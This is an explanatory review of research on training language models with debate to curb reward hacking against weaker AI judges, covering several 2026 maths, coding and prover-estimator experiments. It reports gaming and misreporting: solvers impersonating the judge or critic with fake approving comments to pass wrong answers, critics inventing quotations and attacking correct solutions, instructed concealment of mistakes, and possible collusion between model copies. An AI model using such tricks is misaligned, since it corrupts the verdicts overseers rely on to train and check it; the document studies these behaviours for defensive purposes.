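Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed a judge's verdicts when no model was being trained, but they left open whether rebuttals help a model that learns from those verdicts. Training is a harder test, because a model that practises against the same judge for long enough will find the judge's mistakes. In the best experiment so far, training on a judge's score alone did better at first, then lost accuracy as the model learned to exploit the judge. Training with debate was slower, but it reached a slightly higher accuracy and kept it. The crossover point here is therefore the amount of training after which debate does better.

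### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems. The model writes a solution as the *solver*, then writes a short critique of that solution as the *critic*. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the solver's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the answer, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The judge's weights never change.

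The baseline is plain RLAIF, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique. In a third version, a program rewards the solver by comparing its answer with the true one. This shows roughly how well the solver could do with a perfect judge. The other two versions use true answers only to measure results.

On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The solver starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, so for most of the run a weaker model is supervising a stronger one.

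After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer, so debate doesn't make the model more expensive to use. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would accept even a critic that lies, provided the solver learns to give correct answers. By contrast, earlier work such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made debaters argue for assigned answers and measured the judge's accuracy instead of the solver's.

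### The peak and what follows it

The table shows the highest accuracy on validation problems that each kind of training reached.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate peaks 2.11 percentage points above the baseline, and training with true answers peaks 4.67 points above it, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. This figure is rough, partly because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run's real peak were at the top of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about a third of the gap, and if it were at the bottom, about two thirds. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the baseline at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is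 overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The baseline's accuracy peaks early and then falls, while its reward keeps rising. Debate's accuracy climbs more slowly and levels off about 40% of the way through training. The paper does not give the step at which debate overtakes the baseline, but it can't be much later than that point, because debate's accuracy has by then passed the baseline's peak.

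The size of debate's lead depends on whether the developer can tell when the baseline's accuracy peaks. With true answers for 1,000 problems, a developer could measure accuracy to within about 3 points at each stage, notice a serious decline and go back to an earlier version of the model. Debate would then lead by only about 2 points. A developer without true answers would probably train past the peak, and debate's lead would be larger.

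### How the solver fools the judge

Kenton and colleagues track reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

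Suppose 73 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 9 of the 27 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.68. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 72 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The solver's reward rises from 0.79 to 0.96, although its maths has not improved. The judge is still right 75% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.22.

The MCC fell steadily during baseline training but stayed stable for much longer with debate. The baseline solver's most striking trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% of the way, it did so almost always.

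In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary has typed the eighth by lunchtime, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. Any of the first seven letters may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The solver assumed that the ninth letter would always come next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solver then wrote that the critic, Bob, "can't find flaws" and added several approving comments from an imaginary judge. The real judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer.

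Tricks like this work on almost any problem. With only a fifth of the training data, the baseline's training reward rose faster, but its accuracy on validation problems was worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable problems in a large training set could therefore teach a model to exploit the judge everywhere.

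Solvers trained with debate did not use the same tricks late in training, although they still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### What the critic costs

To keep training stable with two roles, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's. About half of each batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic. If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch, the solver would learn about an eighth as much from each step as it would in the baseline. Each debate also requires the model to write a critique and the judge to read it. Giving the two roles separate weights would double the memory needed.

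Debate's lower learning rate complicates the comparison. A baseline trained at a quarter of the learning rate would presumably also take longer to start exploiting the judge, and the three baseline runs do not test this because they differ only in their random seeds. But slower learning does not obviously explain debate's higher peak. The team also matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that the solver stopped improving consistently after about 40% of the run and the critic after about 25%. This suggests that debate had stabilized and was not just delayed. A baseline with the lower learning rate and the same total compute would show whether the learning rate explains the difference.

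The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before deciding how to attack it. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

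Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

A short critique can still be decisive. In one late example, the solver claimed that an expression reached its minimum at a value its variables could not produce. The critic explained the error in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solver. But 100 words may be too few for a subtler error, so the limit that prevents manipulation may also let some mistakes through.

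The critic can also recognise whether a solution is correct better than it can persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used true answers to reward it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. A developer who has true answers for some problems could therefore try using them to train a better judge before training with debate.

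### Weaker judges and cheaper fixes

If debate works by giving the judge access to some of the stronger model's ability, it should help a weaker judge more. Kenton and colleagues tested this by removing the judge's hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver then exploited the judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. Training with the weakened judge, a critic and a reply produced a solver almost as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and a critic but no reply.

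In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal showed no benefit, so whether the extra round is worth adding depends on the judge's ability. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote its claims in capital letters, and the solver replied in the same style. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read both sides.

The team also told the solver to give wrong answers and hide its mistakes. Training largely overrode this instruction, with or without a critic, because the solver could win more easily by solving the problem. This is a mild test of whether debate prevents deception, because the deception came from an instruction rather than a goal of the model's own, and the reward favoured correct answers from the start.

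Two simpler fixes did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than one that gave a single score, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the maths. Preliminary experiments that allowed draws, or that used an existing model as a critic without training it, did no better than the baseline.

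### Does the critic need training too?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment, also from 2026, in which Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an easier set of maths problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version with two critic turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

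A solver can improve even if the judge rejects most correct answers. If the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer still gets four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. But the two rates might converge as the critic gets better at attacking answers, which would leave the solver with nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems, most of which the Qwen3 model had already mastered. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. But Kenton and colleagues' critics also dominated the debate when they could write without a length limit, so the rules of the debate probably matter too. With a stronger judge, Wells and colleagues found no clear difference between debate and training on the judge's score alone, though they ran each version only once.

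Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to find out which parts of debate matter without training a model at all. In their 2026 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The team then imitated training by *best-of-n* selection, which draws n solutions at random from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If r is a solution's rank in a pool of N, with the judge's favourite ranked N, the chance of selecting it is

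(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite from a pool of 50 is chosen 2% of the time when n = 1 and 18% of the time when n = 10. Selecting the most damaging critiques in the same way simulates training the critic.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic reversed this, but a fixed critic that the team had only prompted did about as well as one whose best attacks the team selected. Rebuttals helped only on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, where unselected rebuttals also did about as well as selected ones.

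The team also compared debate with letting the solver think for longer, a baseline that debate experiments often leave out. It gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs in the Lean language, where rebuttals made the results worse.

A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques, which made it less noisy. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. If that holds up, several independent critiques from an untrained model would be a competitive, low-compute alternative to an adversarial opponent.

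The method took about 52,500 model calls per question, which cost around $500, plus about $3 for the judge. At that price, the 28 questions in the main experiment would cost $14,000. With so few questions, the team could not rule out a small benefit from selecting critiques.

A fixed critic may also be less useful in real training. Kenton and colleagues' baseline learned to impersonate the judge on one problem and reused the trick on others. Best-of-n selection cannot do this because it handles each question separately. A critic that is good enough against the best of 20 solutions could therefore fail against a solver trained against it for thousands of steps. That would explain why existing models made poor critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

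*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for training the critic. Training the solver and critic together improved factual accuracy in free-form text and correctness in code, and trained critics worked better than fixed ones. However, the method still verifies some of the output, so it doesn't depend on a weak judge's opinion alone. A developer could test this disagreement by training one solver against a fixed critic and another against a learning critic, with equal compute, and checking whether the first solver's accuracy eventually falls.

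### Training with prover-estimator debate

These experiments all let the critic argue freely. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on the stricter protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In that protocol, an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's subclaims, and the prover picks one to dispute. The claims were about long passages of text, and a stronger model checked the last subclaim in each debate.

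Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Guan and Hou rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much, as the table shows.

| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou measured | What happened |
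|---|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Brier score | It fluctuated without consistent improvement |
| Claims split into sensible parts | Whether the parts related to the original claim | They drifted away from it |
| Each side finds a good response to the other | The prover's reward and how far its behaviour changed | The reward stayed negative or near zero, and the behaviour hardly changed |
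| The final check is reliable | Agreement between repeated checks | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that a good strategy can exist even if training can't find it. That is plausible, given the cases Lechner and colleagues constructed in which opposing debaters never learn. They also argue that simply rewarding wins is a poor objective while debaters are still learning what the judge will accept.

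But this experiment is weak evidence for Guan and Hou's claim that the failure is structural. Their main models had only a billion parameters and struggled to split a claim coherently even before the protocol's incentives could affect them. The prover updated its weights once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it at most 20 updates. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, but the largest needed four days for 120 iterations. If the prover barely changed, the experiment shows that training never took effect, and it provides little evidence about where successful training would lead.

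Guan and Hou also did not test whether the protocol handles hidden errors, the problem it was meant to solve. For future work, they propose a more sensible order, making the final checks reliable and training the estimator on well-formed claims before letting the two sides compete. No one has yet done this with a capable model, so the support for prover-estimator debate is still a theorem and not a successful training run.

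### Tasks without answers

Developers need a judge most for work that no program can check, such as research plans or summaries of long documents. Kenton and colleagues used maths because they could measure whether answers were correct, but maths also lets the judge repeat a calculation it doubts. If a critic complains that a research plan is too ambitious, the judge may have no calculation to repeat, and the more persuasive side could win. Even in maths, the critic learned to exploit ambiguous wording, and a research plan contains much more of it.

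Results on factual questions are also discouraging. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but did not reliably help the weaker AI judges that this kind of training relies on. Their debaters were assigned positions and received no training, so the evidence about training with debate is indirect.

Debate may work better on tasks where finding one error is enough to decide the verdict than it does on maths. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic pointed out a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem to reach the right verdict. In a security review, a single confirmed flaw is often enough to reject a program.

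A model could also use the baseline solver's tricks, such as impersonating a judge or claiming false authority, in any kind of writing, not only maths. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that training on a judge's score alone led to reward hacking in every setup they tried. So the baseline's decline seems more likely to carry over to other tasks than debate's resistance to it.

Debate would also have to compete with other methods. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one in which a strong model uses a reference answer to write a list of criteria for each question, and a judge scores responses against the list. On medical and scientific questions, this consistently beat asking a judge for an overall score. The method needs reference answers, but a developer may have those even where no program can check a response. Kenton and colleagues did not compare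 debate with this method, or with updating the judge during training, which might make the judge's weaknesses harder to exploit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on open-ended tasks by training small models and using a much stronger model that isn't involved in training as a stand-in for the truth. This would be fairly cheap, but the stronger model might miss the same errors as the judge, especially if the same company made both. Human experts should therefore grade a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them.

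The size of that sample depends on how large a difference the test must detect. Experts would have to grade about 7,000 answers from each method to detect a difference as small as the one between the methods' peaks in maths, with 80% reliability at the usual 95% confidence. If long training had lowered the baseline's accuracy by 10 points, about 300 answers from each would be enough. A test should therefore compare the methods well past the baseline's expected peak, where the practical benefit of debate should be greatest and easiest to measure.

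Even success on open-ended tasks would not show that debate works against models that would deceive their overseers, because two copies of such a model could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to avoid this by starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and using the competition between them to prevent them from becoming so. Researchers could test this by training a model to collude, then checking whether debate training stops the collusion or teaches the model to hide it.
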